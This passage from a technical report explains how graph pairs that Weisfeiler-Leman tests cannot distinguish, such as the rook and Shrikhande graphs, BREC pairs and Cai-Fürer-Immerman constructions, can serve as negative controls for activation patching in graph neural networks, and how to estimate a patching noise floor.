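If two strongly regular graphs have the same four parameters, 3-WL cannot distinguish them. The equivalent test, 2-FWL, starts with three colours for pairs of nodes: a node with itself, two adjacent nodes, and two non-adjacent nodes. In a graph with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2), if nodes $u$ and $w$ are adjacent, the other 14 nodes always consist of 2 neighbours of both, 3 of $u$ only, 3 of $w$ only and 6 of neither. If they are non-adjacent, the counts are 2, 4, 4 and 4. All pairs of one colour therefore have the same counts, and the test stops without splitting any colour.

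The smallest example is the 4×4 rook graph and the Shrikhande graph, which both have these parameters. The nodes of the rook graph are the squares of a 4×4 board, and two squares are connected if a rook can move directly from one to the other. The Shrikhande graph can use the same squares, on a board whose opposite sides are joined. Each square is connected to the four beside it and the two next to it along one fixed diagonal direction.

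The rook graph has eight four-cliques (sets of four nodes that all share edges with one another), one for each row and column, while the Shrikhande graph has none. Each node's six neighbours form two separate triangles in the rook graph and a six-node ring in the Shrikhande graph. Ordinary message passing within these neighbourhoods also cannot tell the two graphs apart.

SR25 is a set of 15 strongly regular graphs with parameters (25, 12, 5, 6). They form 105 pairs, and 3-WL cannot distinguish the two graphs in any pair.

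Two further families satisfy stricter conditions. In a graph that satisfies the 4-vertex condition, the number of edges among the common neighbours of two nodes depends only on whether those two nodes are adjacent. Two such graphs with the same parameters and the same number for adjacent nodes have equally many four-cliques, so counting four-cliques no longer separates them. Distance-regular graphs extend strong regularity to longer distances. For any nodes $u$ and $w$, the number of nodes at distance $i$ from $u$ and distance $j$ from $w$ depends only on $i$, $j$ and the distance between $u$ and $w$.

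Some tests separate pairs like these. Yang ran 3-WL on the edges of each graph instead of its nodes, treating two edges as neighbours if they share a node. This separated all 105 pairs in SR25.

### What BREC contains

BREC, a dataset by Wang and Zhang, includes most of these families. Its 400 pairs fall into four main categories: 60 basic, 140 regular, 100 extension and 100 Cai-Fürer-Immerman. The Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction can produce pairs of any difficulty. The table divides the regular pairs further.

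| Part of BREC | Pairs | Where the graphs come from | Pairs that 3-WL distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | Search of 10-node graphs | 60 |
| Simple regular | 50 | Search of regular graphs with 6 to 10 nodes | 50 |
| Strongly regular | 50 | Public catalogues, 16 to 35 nodes | 0 |
| 4-vertex condition | 20 | Simplest pairs in a public catalogue | 0 |
| Distance-regular | 20 | Simplest pairs in a public catalogue | 0 |
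| Extension | 100 | Mostly 10-node graphs that resist particular additions to message passing | 100 |
| Cai-Fürer-Immerman | 100 | Construction with up to 198 nodes | 60 |

To find the basic pairs, Wang and Zhang ran 1-WL on 11.7 million 10-node graphs and stored each result as a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the colour counts are the same. About 0.7% of the graphs (83,074) shared a hash with at least one other graph. From these they drew 60 pairs of non-regular graphs at random.

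The extension pairs are for testing networks that receive extra information, such as counts of certain small subgraphs around each node. Wang and Zhang made ten of these pairs by adding a virtual node to existing graphs.

Only the 400 designated pairs are suitable as controls. Wang and Zhang mention that the 800 graphs could form 319,600 pairs, but many of these combine graphs of different sizes, which 1-WL distinguishes at once.

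### Why a regular pair cannot detect a wrong pairing

When every node in a regular pair has the same input, any pairing of nodes between the two graphs preserves colours, as all 720 pairings do for the ring and the two triangles. A donor state from the wrong node is therefore identical to one from the right node.

A regular pair can still expose other faults. For example, if the code writes a first-layer state into the second layer of the toy network, a 3 replaces a 9 and the output drops from 54 to 48.

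Regular pairs can also fail to show that a network has access to information about the graph that 1-WL does not use. The early graph neural network ChebNet uses the Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the graph's edges, and rescales it by its largest eigenvalue. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* proves that ChebNet can distinguish two non-regular graphs that 1-WL cannot if their largest eigenvalues differ. In the paper's experiments, ChebNet separated all but 71 of the 600 EXP pairs. In a regular graph, however, the Laplacian turns equal node states into zeros, so the eigenvalue makes no difference. An experimenter who used only regular pairs would therefore wrongly conclude that 1-WL limits ChebNet.

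Wrong pairings are still a problem in networks that store states for pairs of nodes. A strongly regular graph with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2) has 256 ordered pairs of nodes: 16 of a node with itself, 96 adjacent and 144 non-adjacent. The patch effect must be zero if the code replaces each state with one of the same type, but it need not be zero if the code mixes types. No pairing of single nodes can preserve all the types, because that would make the graphs isomorphic, so the experimenter has to pair the 256 states directly.

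### Decalin and bicyclopentyl

Decalin and bicyclopentyl are a small non-regular pair from chemistry. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Without their hydrogen atoms, both have 10 nodes and 11 edges.

In decalin, the carbons can have numbers 1 to 10 around the outside, with an additional edge 1-6 across the middle. Replacing edges 5-6 and 10-1 with 5-1 and 10-6 gives bicyclopentyl. 1-WL divides the nodes of both graphs into the same three classes:

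| Class | Nodes | Neighbours | Toy state after layer 1 | Toy state after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1, 6 | one junction, two near | 4 | 14 |
| Near | 2, 5, 7, 10 | one junction, one far | 3 | 10 |
| Far | 3, 4, 8, 9 | one near, one far | 3 | 9 |

The toy network outputs 104 for both graphs. Their rings differ in length, so the graphs have different numbers of closed five-step walks, which end at the node where they started. Decalin has none. Bicyclopentyl has 20, because a walk can go around either of its two rings, from any of the ring's five nodes, in either direction.

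There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to pair the nodes, and only $2! \times 4! \times 4! = 1{,}152$ of them preserve colours, or 1 in 3,150. Pairing nodes by number is one of these. A realistic mistake would be to count from 0 in one part of the code and from 1 in another, so that each node receives the state of the next one: node 1 from node 2, and so on, with node 10 receiving from node 1. On the ring and the triangles, this mistake has no effect. On decalin and bicyclopentyl, with decalin as the receiving graph, single-node patches in the two-layer toy network show it:

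| Patched node | Effect of patching after layer 1 | Effect of patching after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 or 7 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 9 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 or 10 | +3 | +4 |
| All ten | −2 | 0 |

Four of the ten single-node patches reveal the mistake after the first layer, and eight after the second, when near and far nodes have different states. Patching all ten nodes after the last layer doesn't reveal it, because this only reorders the states that the readout sums. The experimenter should therefore patch nodes one at a time and include layers late enough for all the colours to have appeared.

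### Checking a candidate pair

The experimenter should first run 1-WL on both graphs together, starting from the features that the network will receive and using one shared table of colours. If the code runs the test on each graph separately and numbers the colours afresh, colour 3 in one graph may mean something different from colour 3 in the other. When the test ends, each colour must appear the same number of times in both graphs.

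Equal outputs from one network don't establish that 1-WL can't distinguish two graphs. In *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, a GIN with three layers and random weights failed to separate 386 pairs of eight-node graphs, 74 more than 1-WL did. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the tolerance for calling two outputs equal or from the small number of layers. A network with more layers or other weights might separate the additional pairs, so patching between them isn't guaranteed to have zero effect.

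The second check is that the graphs are not isomorphic. Wang and Zhang note that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for deciding this in general, but exact software easily handles graphs of ten or twenty nodes. It is often simpler to find a count that isomorphic graphs must share but these two do not, such as the number of triangles, four-cliques or closed five-step walks.

### Adding node features

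BREC gives every node the same feature vector. Other features are safe if they depend only on a node's final 1-WL colour, such as the number of neighbours, because they cannot split a colour class. The number of attached hydrogen atoms is also safe for decalin and bicyclopentyl, where it is one at each junction and two elsewhere.

Features can also give a regular pair more colours. In the ring and the two triangles, numbered as before, nodes 1 and 4 can have type X, nodes 2 and 5 type Y, and nodes 3 and 6 type Z. Every node in both graphs then has one neighbour of each of the other two types, so the pair is still indistinguishable, but only 8 of the 720 pairings preserve colours. If the types are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, every state in the toy network becomes 6 after one layer, and the types can no longer be told apart. Giving a node's own state double weight keeps them distinct, with states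 7, 8 and 9.

Adding the same features to both graphs can make them distinguishable. If only node 1 is marked in each graph, its two neighbours share an edge in the triangles but not in the ring, and 1-WL separates the graphs in the second round. Chemical features can have the same effect. A ring label on atoms doesn't help distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, since all carbons in both molecules lie in rings, but a ring label on bonds does, because the bond between bicyclopentyl's two rings lies in neither.

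Positional encodings, features that describe where a node lies in the graph, need particular care. One common type is the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after a given number of steps. After three steps, this probability is 0 in the ring and 1/4 in a triangle. For decalin and bicyclopentyl, the probabilities agree for up to four steps and differ at the fifth.

Encodings based on the Laplacian's eigenvectors are harder to judge. Networks given the complete set can exceed 1-WL, but Flora and colleagues prove that a network relying on a truncated set can fail on graphs that 1-WL distinguishes. In *Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning*, Pellegrin, Fesser and Weber (2025) report that the first pair in BREC's basic category remains indistinguishable with a single eigenvector or with two-step return probabilities, but not with related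 encodings computed on groups of nodes. They also follow the convention of flipping the signs of eigenvectors at random, which alone can produce a nonzero patch effect. The experimenter should fix the signs, round the encodings enough to remove numerical error, and rerun 1-WL with them as starting colours.

### Which pair for which purpose

The last column of the table assumes identical node features, except for EXP, which has its own.

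| Purpose | Pair | Nodes per graph | Strongest test that fails | Known difference | Detects wrong pairings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the code by hand | Ring and two triangles | 6 | 1-WL | 0 and 2 triangles | No |
| Keep both graphs connected | Prism and $K_{3,3}$ | 6 | 1-WL | 2 and 0 triangles | No |
| Test the node pairing | Decalin and bicyclopentyl | 10 | 1-WL | Rings of six and of five | Yes |
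| Repeat that test on many pairs | BREC basic | 10 | 1-WL | Varies | Yes |
| Use larger regular graphs | CSL | 41 | 1-WL | Skip length | No |
| Include different node types | EXP | 33 to 73 | 1-WL | Whether the formula is satisfiable | Yes |
| Control a network limited by 3-WL | Rook and Shrikhande graphs | 16 | 3-WL | 8 and 0 four-cliques | Only in states of node pairs |
| Repeat that control on many pairs | SR25 | 25 | 3-WL | Varies | Only in states of node pairs |

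## Building pairs of any difficulty with the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction

3-WL cannot distinguish the strongly regular pairs, but a more powerful network may, so a negative control for that network needs a harder pair. In *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992) showed how to build, for any $k$, a pair that $k$-WL cannot distinguish. Until then, researchers had hoped that a fixed or slowly growing $k$ might distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs.

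The construction starts from a small graph, the backbone, and replaces each of its nodes with a group of nodes called a gadget. It produces two graphs that differ only in how one pair of gadgets is connected. The six-node ring and the two triangles are a reduced form of its smallest example.

### The recipe

The backbone must be connected, and each of its nodes needs at least two neighbours. The steps are:

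1. For each backbone node $v$ and each neighbour $w$, create two outer nodes, $a(v,w)$ and $b(v,w)$.
2. For each set $S$ of neighbours of $v$ with an even number of members, including the empty set, create an inner node $m(v,S)$.
3. Join $m(v,S)$ to $a(v,w)$ if $w$ is in $S$, and to $b(v,w)$ if it is not.
4. For each backbone edge $vw$, add two straight links, from $a(v,w)$ to $a(w,v)$ and from $b(v,w)$ to $b(w,v)$. This completes the untwisted graph.
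5. For the twisted graph, choose one backbone edge and cross its links, so that each $a$ meets a $b$.

The smallest backbone that defeats 3-WL is $K_4$, four nodes that all share edges with one another. Each backbone node has three neighbours, and a set of three has four even subsets, so every gadget has these four inner nodes:

| Set $S$ | Towards neighbour 1 | Towards neighbour 2 | Towards neighbour 3 |
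|---|---|---|---|
| empty | b | b | b |
| {1, 2} | a | a | b |
| {1, 3} | a | b | a |
| {2, 3} | b | a | a |

Each gadget has 10 nodes, including its six outer nodes, and the whole graph has 40. Every node has three neighbours. An inner node has one for each column of the table. An outer node has two inner neighbours, because each letter occurs twice in every column, and one neighbour in another gadget. Each graph therefore has 60 edges, and without node features 1-WL gives all nodes in both graphs the same colour.

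### Moving and cancelling twists

The names $a$ and $b$ are arbitrary, and renaming can move a twist. Suppose a gadget $v$ has neighbours $w$ and $x$, and we swap the names $a(v,w)$ and $b(v,w)$, and also $a(v,x)$ and $b(v,x)$. An inner node that had the set $S$ now corresponds to the set obtained from $S$ by removing whichever of $w$ and $x$ it contains and adding whichever it lacks. The size of the set changes by two or not at all, so it is still even, and the gadget still follows the recipe.

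But the links towards $w$ and $x$ have both changed type. If both were crossed, both are now straight, so the two twists cancel. If only the links towards $w$ were crossed, only those towards $x$ are crossed now, so the twist has moved. Repeating the step at the next gadget moves the twist further, along any path in the backbone. Because the backbone is connected, any two twists can be brought together and cancelled. A graph with an even number of twists is therefore isomorphic to the untwisted graph, and a graph with an odd number is isomorphic to the graph with a single twist. $K_4$ has six edges, so there are 64 ways to choose which ones to cross. Up to isomorphism, 32 of these give the untwisted graph and 32 give the graph with a single twist.

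Some other renaming might still remove a single twist. To rule that out, we try to choose one inner node from every gadget so that all the choices agree. Two chosen nodes agree if the outer nodes they use towards each other are linked. In the untwisted graph, the inner nodes with empty sets all agree, because they use only $b$ nodes.

No such choice exists in the twisted graph. Each gadget's chosen node is adjacent to an even number of $a$ nodes, so the total over all gadgets is even. But if the choices agreed, each straight backbone edge would contribute zero or two $a$ nodes and the crossed edge exactly one, making the total odd. Cai and colleagues use the same kind of parity argument, counting how often a supposed isomorphism sends an $a$ node to a $b$ node.

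The argument assumes that an isomorphism takes inner nodes to inner nodes. Cai and colleagues guarantee this by giving the inner nodes their own colour. With $K_4$ the colours are unnecessary. Each gadget contains four six-node cycles, and any cycle that passes through more than one gadget has at least nine nodes. Each inner node lies on three six-node cycles and each outer node on two, so every isomorphism takes inner nodes to inner nodes. *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs* (2025) treats uncoloured graphs more generally, and the choice of crossed edge makes no difference up to isomorphism there either.

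### Inner nodes only

The outer nodes carry information between gadgets, but direct edges can replace them. *An Upper Bound on the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension* (2024) notes that the literature uses two versions of the construction. For a backbone like $K_4$, their gadgets have 10 and 4 nodes. The smaller version keeps only the inner nodes and joins two in neighbouring gadgets if they agree on the backbone edge between those gadgets. If that edge is crossed, it joins those that disagree instead.

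When the backbone is a triangle, each gadget has two inner nodes, one for the empty set and one for the full set. In the untwisted graph, the three empty-set nodes form one triangle and the three full-set nodes form another. Crossing one backbone edge joins the triangles into a six-node ring. In the numbering used so far, the gadgets are {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}, and the crossing replaces edges 3-1 and 6-4 with 3-4 and 6-1.

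With $K_4$ as backbone, the smaller version has 16 nodes. Each node agrees with two of the four nodes in each of the other three gadgets, so it has six neighbours. To count common neighbours, there are two cases:

- Two nodes in different gadgets have one common neighbour in each of the two remaining gadgets. That neighbour must match both of them, which settles two of its three choices, and the even-number rule settles the third. The total is 2, whether or not the two nodes are adjacent.
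- Two nodes in the same gadget are never adjacent. Any two rows of the table above differ in exactly two columns, so the nodes can share neighbours only in the one gadget where their letters agree, and there they share 2.

Crossing an edge swaps "agree" and "disagree" between two gadgets without changing these counts, so both graphs are strongly regular with parameters (16, 6, 2, 2).

A four-clique must contain one node from each gadget, and all four nodes must agree, so the twisted graph has no four-cliques. In the untwisted graph, each four-clique corresponds to a set of backbone edges that meets every backbone node an even number of times. $K_4$ has eight such sets (the empty set, four triangles and three four-node cycles), so the untwisted graph has eight four-cliques.

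The four cliques from the empty set and the three four-node cycles don't overlap and together cover all 16 nodes, and so do the four cliques from the triangles. Each clique in the first group shares exactly one node with each clique in the second, so the two groups are the rows and columns of a chessboard, and the untwisted graph is the 4×4 rook graph. The only other graph with the same parameters is the Shrikhande graph, so the twisted graph must be the Shrikhande graph. *On identity Seidel switches* (2026) traces it to the exceptional case in a classification by Shrikhande.

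### Why treewidth sets the level

Cai and colleagues use a game to prove that strong Weisfeiler-Lehman tests can't distinguish their pairs. Two players share $k$ pairs of pebbles. The first player puts one pebble of a pair on a node of either graph, and the second player puts its partner on a node of the other. The first player may reuse pairs, and wins if the pebbled nodes ever differ in their colours or in the edges among them. The full game also lets the first player choose whole sets of nodes, to match the counting in the tests. Choosing sets doesn't help on these graphs, because a pebble on one inner node already identifies every node in its gadget.

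If the second player can keep playing forever without losing with $k$ pairs of pebbles, $(k-1)$-FWL cannot distinguish the graphs. For $k$ above 2, $(k-1)$-FWL distinguishes the same pairs of graphs as $k$-WL.

On the $K_4$ pair, the first player cannot win with three pairs of pebbles. At least one of the four gadgets is always free of pebbles, and the second player can treat the twist as lying on an edge of that gadget. The other three gadgets and the links between them are then the same in both graphs, so the second player can copy every position. When the first player picks up a pebble to put it in the free gadget, the second player first moves the twist towards the gadget the pebble has left. With four pairs on the 16-node version, the first player wins by marking a four-clique of the rook graph. Therefore 3-WL cannot distinguish the pair, but 4-WL can.

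For other backbones, the same strategy becomes a game of cops and robber on the backbone. *Compressing CFI Graphs and Lower Bounds for the Weisfeiler-Leman Refinements* (2023) describes the close connection between this game and the pebble game. The pebbled gadgets are the cops and the twist is the robber, who can run any distance along the backbone but cannot pass a cop, and who sees where a cop is about to land. The treewidth of a graph, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, is one less than the number of cops needed to catch the robber. It is 1 for a tree with at least one edge, 2 for a ring and $n-1$ for a graph of $n$ nodes in which every pair shares an edge.

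A backbone of treewidth $t$ therefore gives a pair that $t$-WL cannot separate but $(t+1)$-WL can. Sources number the tests differently, so this needs to be checked against them. *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm to Decompose Graphs* (2019) gives the modern condition, under which the $k$-dimensional test fails if the backbone has treewidth at least $k+1$ and each of its nodes has at least two neighbours. The paper's $k$-dimensional test is called $k$-FWL in this report. $K_4$ has treewidth 3, so by this condition 2-FWL fails on the pair built from it, and 2-FWL is equivalent to 3-WL.

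The 1992 paper uses a condition on separators instead of treewidth. A separator is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half of the backbone's nodes. If every separator has at least $s+1$ nodes, the second player wins with $s$ pairs of pebbles. This condition works well for large backbones but is weak for small ones. In $K_4$, any two nodes form a separator because removing them leaves two, which is half, so the original theorem covers only one pair of pebbles, while the treewidth condition covers three.

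Counting patterns is another way to find the same level. A homomorphism maps the nodes of a small pattern into a graph so that every edge of the pattern lands on an edge, and $k$-FWL separates two graphs exactly when some pattern of treewidth at most $k$ has different numbers of homomorphisms into them. *Symmetric Algebraic Circuits and Homomorphism Polynomials* (2025) applies this to the version with inner nodes only, where the numbers can differ only for patterns with at least the backbone's treewidth. When the backbone is $K_4$, they differ for the backbone itself, which has 192 homomorphisms into the rook graph, 24 for each four-clique, and none into the Shrikhande graph. Both graphs have 32 triangles, which have treewidth 2.

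### A twist without a location

The twist has no location for a researcher to find by patching between the two graphs. By the renaming argument, moving it to another backbone edge gives an isomorphic graph, and the network's output is the same. *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Conjunctive Queries* (2023) defines the twisted graph without a crossed edge, by using odd subsets instead of even ones at one backbone node.

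Suppose a researcher makes an attribution map by replacing the ring's edges one at a time with edges from the two triangles, in both layers of the toy network. Replacing 3-4 with 3-1 raises the output from 54 to 56. These replacements can't measure the effect of edge 1-2, because both graphs contain it.

Exchanging the numbers 1 and 4 in the donor makes its triangles {2, 3, 4} and {1, 5, 6}. It now shares edges 3-4 and 6-1 with the ring but has 2-4 and 1-5 in place of 1-2 and 4-5. Replacing 1-2 with 1-5 raises the output to 56, and edge 3-4 no longer has an effect to measure. The ring and the network are unchanged, and the donor is still two triangles, yet the map highlights different edges. The highlighted edges therefore depend on the chosen node pairing and don't show where the network detects the twist.

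On the 16-node pair, crossing one backbone edge changes 8 of the 48 edges. The symmetries of the Shrikhande graph can take any of its edges to any other. When the graph is drawn on a 4×4 board with opposite sides joined, shifting every square by the same amount takes any node to any other, and another symmetry rotates the six directions in which a node has neighbours. If the nodes have identical features and the network ignores how the nodes are numbered, any score it assigns to edges from this graph alone must therefore be the same for all 48. A map of edge scores that singles out the eight changed edges must then depend on something besides this graph.

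The effects of several crossings aren't additive either. Suppose a network's outputs on the two graphs differ by $\Delta$, and the researcher crosses backbone edges of the untwisted graph in every layer. Crossing any one of the six $K_4$ edges changes the output by $\Delta$, but crossing any two leaves it unchanged. The six single-edge effects sum to $6\Delta$, although crossing all six edges together has no effect.

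A researcher can check for this problem by moving the twist to each backbone edge in turn and repeating the analysis with nodes paired by name. Highlights that move with the twist result from how the nodes were paired.

### Labels that keep the pair indistinguishable

Without features, the 40-node pair, like other regular pairs, cannot be used to detect wrongly paired nodes in a message-passing network. Unlike many of them, it can be given detailed labels without becoming easier to separate. Cai and colleagues allow every backbone node its own colour, and each pair of outer nodes, $a$ and $b$, can also have a label if both nodes share it.

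With these labels, each $K_4$ gadget has one class of four inner nodes and three classes of two outer nodes. The number of colour-preserving matchings falls to

$$\big(4! \times 2! \times 2! \times 2!\big)^4 = 192^4 \approx 1.36 \text{ billion}$$

out of $40! \approx 8 \times 10^{47}$ pairings. Almost any mistake in the pairing now puts a node into the wrong class, where its state can differ. Pairing nodes by name always preserves the colours, wherever the twist lies.

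Labels that distinguish $a$ from $b$ would ruin the control, because 1-WL would then separate the graphs in its first round. Only the twisted graph has links between an $a$ and a $b$. Node numbers used as features can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues point out that ordinary algorithms can easily tell the graphs apart, because a program given an ordering of the nodes can use it to name each $a$ and $b$ and then check whether the number of twists is odd.

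### Size and other limits

A backbone node with $d$ neighbours becomes a gadget of $2d + 2^{d-1}$ nodes, or $2^{d-1}$ without the outer ones. With ten neighbours, that is 532 or 512 nodes for a single gadget. It therefore pays to choose a backbone whose nodes have few neighbours. The Wagner graph, a ring of eight nodes in which each node also shares an edge with the opposite one, has treewidth 4, like $K_5$, but only three neighbours per node:

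| Backbone | Treewidth | Strongest test that fails | Nodes with outer nodes | Nodes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 1-WL | 18 | 6 |
| $K_4$ | 3 | 3-WL | 40 | 16 |
| Wagner graph | 4 | 4-WL | 80 | 32 |
| $K_5$ | 4 | 4-WL | 80 | 40 |
| $K_6$ | 5 | 5-WL | 156 | 96 |
| $K_7$ | 6 | 6-WL | 308 | 224 |

When each backbone node has three neighbours, the size of the graphs grows only in proportion to the treewidth. *Bounding the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension via a Depth Analysis of I/R-Trees* (2024) uses such backbones with $n$ nodes and treewidth at least $n/24 - 1$, which exist for every sufficiently large even $n$. The resulting graphs have $4n$ nodes if they are built without outer nodes.

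Storing the network's states can exhaust memory before storing the graph does. A network that simulates 4-FWL, the test needed to separate the Wagner pair, stores a state for every ordered list of four nodes, which is about one million states for the 32-node graphs and 41 million for the 80-node graphs.

Each backbone also provides only one pair. *Computational complexity of the Weisfeiler-Leman dimension* (2024) reports that 2-FWL separates the two graphs from all others, so no third graph can be added to a 3-WL control. An experimenter who wants more pairs needs more backbones. Wang and Zhang generated all the graphs with backbones of three to seven nodes and drew the 100 pairs in BREC from them. 4-WL can distinguish 20 of these pairs that 3-WL cannot, and neither test can distinguish another 20.

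The construction is now a common stress test, and *QuIC* (2026), which presents a quantum method for representing graphs, uses it this way. But the treewidth guarantees a zero patch effect only in networks no more powerful than the corresponding WL test. Yang's edge-based version of 3-WL separates a compressed pair over $K_5$ that 4-WL cannot, although on BREC's 100 pairs it separates the same 60 as ordinary 3-WL.

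Trained networks often separate fewer pairs than theory allows. Wang and Zhang trained 16 kinds of network on BREC, and the best on these 100 pairs separated 38. PPGN, a network that stores a state for every pair of nodes and can match 3-WL in theory, separated 23 of the 60 that 3-WL can. Wang and Zhang attribute the shortfall to the graphs' large radius. With outer nodes, it takes three edges to get from an inner node of one gadget to an inner node of the next. A network above the required level can therefore give equal outputs for such a pair, so the experimenter should confirm that it separates the two graphs before using them as a positive control.

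## Running the control and measuring the noise floor

In theory, every patch between an indistinguishable pair has an effect of exactly zero, but the computed effect may be 0.0000003, and the experimenter has to decide whether this is rounding or a fault. That requires an estimate of the noise floor, the size of patch effect that numerical error and randomness produce when the true effect is zero. An exact zero also needs checking, because code that never writes the donor's activations into the receiving run gives zero for every patch.

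### The procedure

1. Fix the network. Put it in evaluation mode, turn dropout off, run each graph in a batch of its own, and use double precision if the code allows it.
2. Compute the matching. Run 1-WL on both graphs together, with the features that the network receives, and pair nodes of the same final colour.
3. Run both graphs without patches. Save the node states after every layer and record the two outputs, which should agree up to rounding.
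4. Compare the saved states of each node and its partner, layer by layer. These should also agree up to rounding.
5. Patch one node at one layer and record the raw effect. Repeat this for every node and layer, then for all nodes of a layer together, and then with the roles of the two graphs exchanged.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with isomorphic copies of each graph as donors, using the known renumbering as the matching. The effects give the noise floor.
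7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a positive control, a pair of graphs that the network does separate.

Step 4 catches many faults before any patching, but it doesn't test the patching code. Only step 5 tests that code on graphs with different edges, and only step 7 shows that the code can produce an effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large patches and moving to smaller ones when exploring a language model. Single-node patches matter more in this control because errors can cancel in large patches, as with decalin and bicyclopentyl.

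The output measure should be continuous. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy and rank miss any contribution that doesn't cross a threshold. In a negative control, these measures make faulty code look correct, because a wrong patch often leaves the predicted class unchanged. The raw output before any conversion to probabilities is the safest choice.

The usual normalised score is undefined here because it divides by the difference between the two unpatched outputs, which is zero. Rounding error often makes the computed difference slightly nonzero, so the division runs without an error message. If the outputs differ by 0.0000001 and a patch has an effect of 0.0000002, the score is 2, which looks like a very strong effect. The experimenter can instead divide the patch effects by the output difference of the positive control to put them on a meaningful scale.

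The guarantee of zero effect holds for any weights, so an experimenter can test the code on an untrained network, but the positive control may need a trained one. Wang and Zhang tested DS-GNN, which passes messages within many subgraphs of the input, on the 400 graph pairs in BREC. DS-GNN separated 80 pairs with random weights and 222 after training.

### Why the readings are not exactly zero

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A message-passing layer typically adds each node's messages in the order of the edge list. Partner nodes in the two graphs receive the same messages, but perhaps in a different order. On a graphics processor, many additions run in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, so even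 two runs on the same graph can differ in their last digits.

Later layers can make these errors larger. In the toy network on the six-node ring, each layer triples both the node states and any error that is equal in every node's state. After ten layers, a state of 1 grows to 59,049 and a typical single-precision error of 0.00000006 grows to about 0.0035, so the relative error stays the same. But if the next step subtracts 59,048, as a normalisation step might, the result is 1 with an error of about 0.0035.

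Pairs of regular graphs tend to have a lower noise floor than other pairs. When all of a node's neighbours have the same state, exchanging them in the sum changes nothing, so the effects are often exactly zero. A noise floor measured on the ring and the two triangles may be too low for decalin and bicyclopentyl, so the isomorphic copies in step 6 should come from the same graphs as the control.

An experimenter can test the patching code alone by avoiding rounding. Single precision represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If a network only adds and multiplies whole numbers and stays below this limit, its results are exact whatever the order of operations, so any nonzero effect is a fault. The toy network on the ring meets these conditions for 13 layers.

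Switching a trained network from single to double precision helps to show whether an effect comes from rounding. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about 500 million. An effect of 0.0000003 that comes from rounding should almost vanish, while an effect with another cause stays about the same.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

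The simplest rule is to ignore any difference below a small threshold, such as 0.0001. Wang and Zhang tested this rule on unpatched outputs. For each pair in BREC, they trained a network to tell the two graphs apart, ran it on copies of each graph with the nodes randomly renumbered, and averaged the outputs. They then compared the averages for the two different graphs. They also compared averages from two sets of copies of the same graph, which should agree. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 400, that each rule called different.

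| Network | Same graph, threshold 0.0001 | Same graph, threshold 0.1 | Different graphs, threshold 0.1 | Different graphs, paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN | 189 | 107 | 339 | 233 |
| KC-SetGNN | 237 | 0 | 211 | 211 |
| GSN | 4 | 0 | 254 | 254 |
| DropGNN | 400 | 400 | 400 | 177 |

KC-SetGNN stores states for small sets of nodes, GSN receives counts of small subgraphs as features, and DropGNN deletes nodes at random. All the entries for the same graph should be zero. A threshold of 0.1 works well for KC-SetGNN and GSN, where it agrees with the paired test described below. For PPGN, it still gives 107 false alarms. PPGN also appears to separate 339 pairs of different graphs, but at least 69 of these separations are false, because PPGN cannot separate any pair that 3-WL cannot, and 3-WL separates only 270.

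The right threshold also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the weights of a linear last layer by 1,000 makes every difference between outputs 1,000 times larger without changing what the network can distinguish. Wang and Zhang trained with a loss based on the angle between the two outputs partly because a loss based on distance could reward a network for magnifying rounding errors.

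They also tried the largest difference between copies of the same graph as the threshold for all pairs. This left GSN's result at 254 but reduced PPGN's from 233 to 0, because a single noisy pair sets the threshold for all the others. The noise floor should therefore come from the pair under test.

### The paired test

Wang and Zhang compare the average difference with how much the differences vary. They make $q = 32$ randomly renumbered copies of each graph, $G_1, \dots, G_q$ and $H_1, \dots, H_q$. The network $f$ gives each copy an output of $d = 16$ numbers, and the test uses the differences

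$$\mathbf{d}_i = f(G_i) - f(H_i)$$

If the network can't distinguish the graphs, these differences should scatter around zero. Hotelling's $T^2$, a version of the $t$-test for several numbers at once, measures whether they do:

$$T^2 = q\, \bar{\mathbf{d}}^{\top} S^{-1}\, \bar{\mathbf{d}}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{d}}$ is the average difference and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the differences, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Multiplying all outputs by 1,000 leaves $T^2$ unchanged. If the differences are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, $T^2$ exceeds the following threshold 5% of the time:

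$$\frac{(q-1)\,d}{q-d}\, F_{d,\,q-d} = \frac{31 \times 16}{16} \times 2.333 \approx 72.34$$

The number 2.333 is the value that an F-distribution with 16 and 16 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time.

A second test, the reliability check, replaces $H$ with a renumbered copy of $G$. The network counts as separating the pair only if $T^2$ is above the threshold for $G$ and $H$ and below it for $G$ and its copy. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power*, describe the check as a guard against numerical error. They used the procedure on two networks that can separate no more pairs than 3-WL can. These separated 209 and 223 pairs, consistent with 3-WL's limit of 270.

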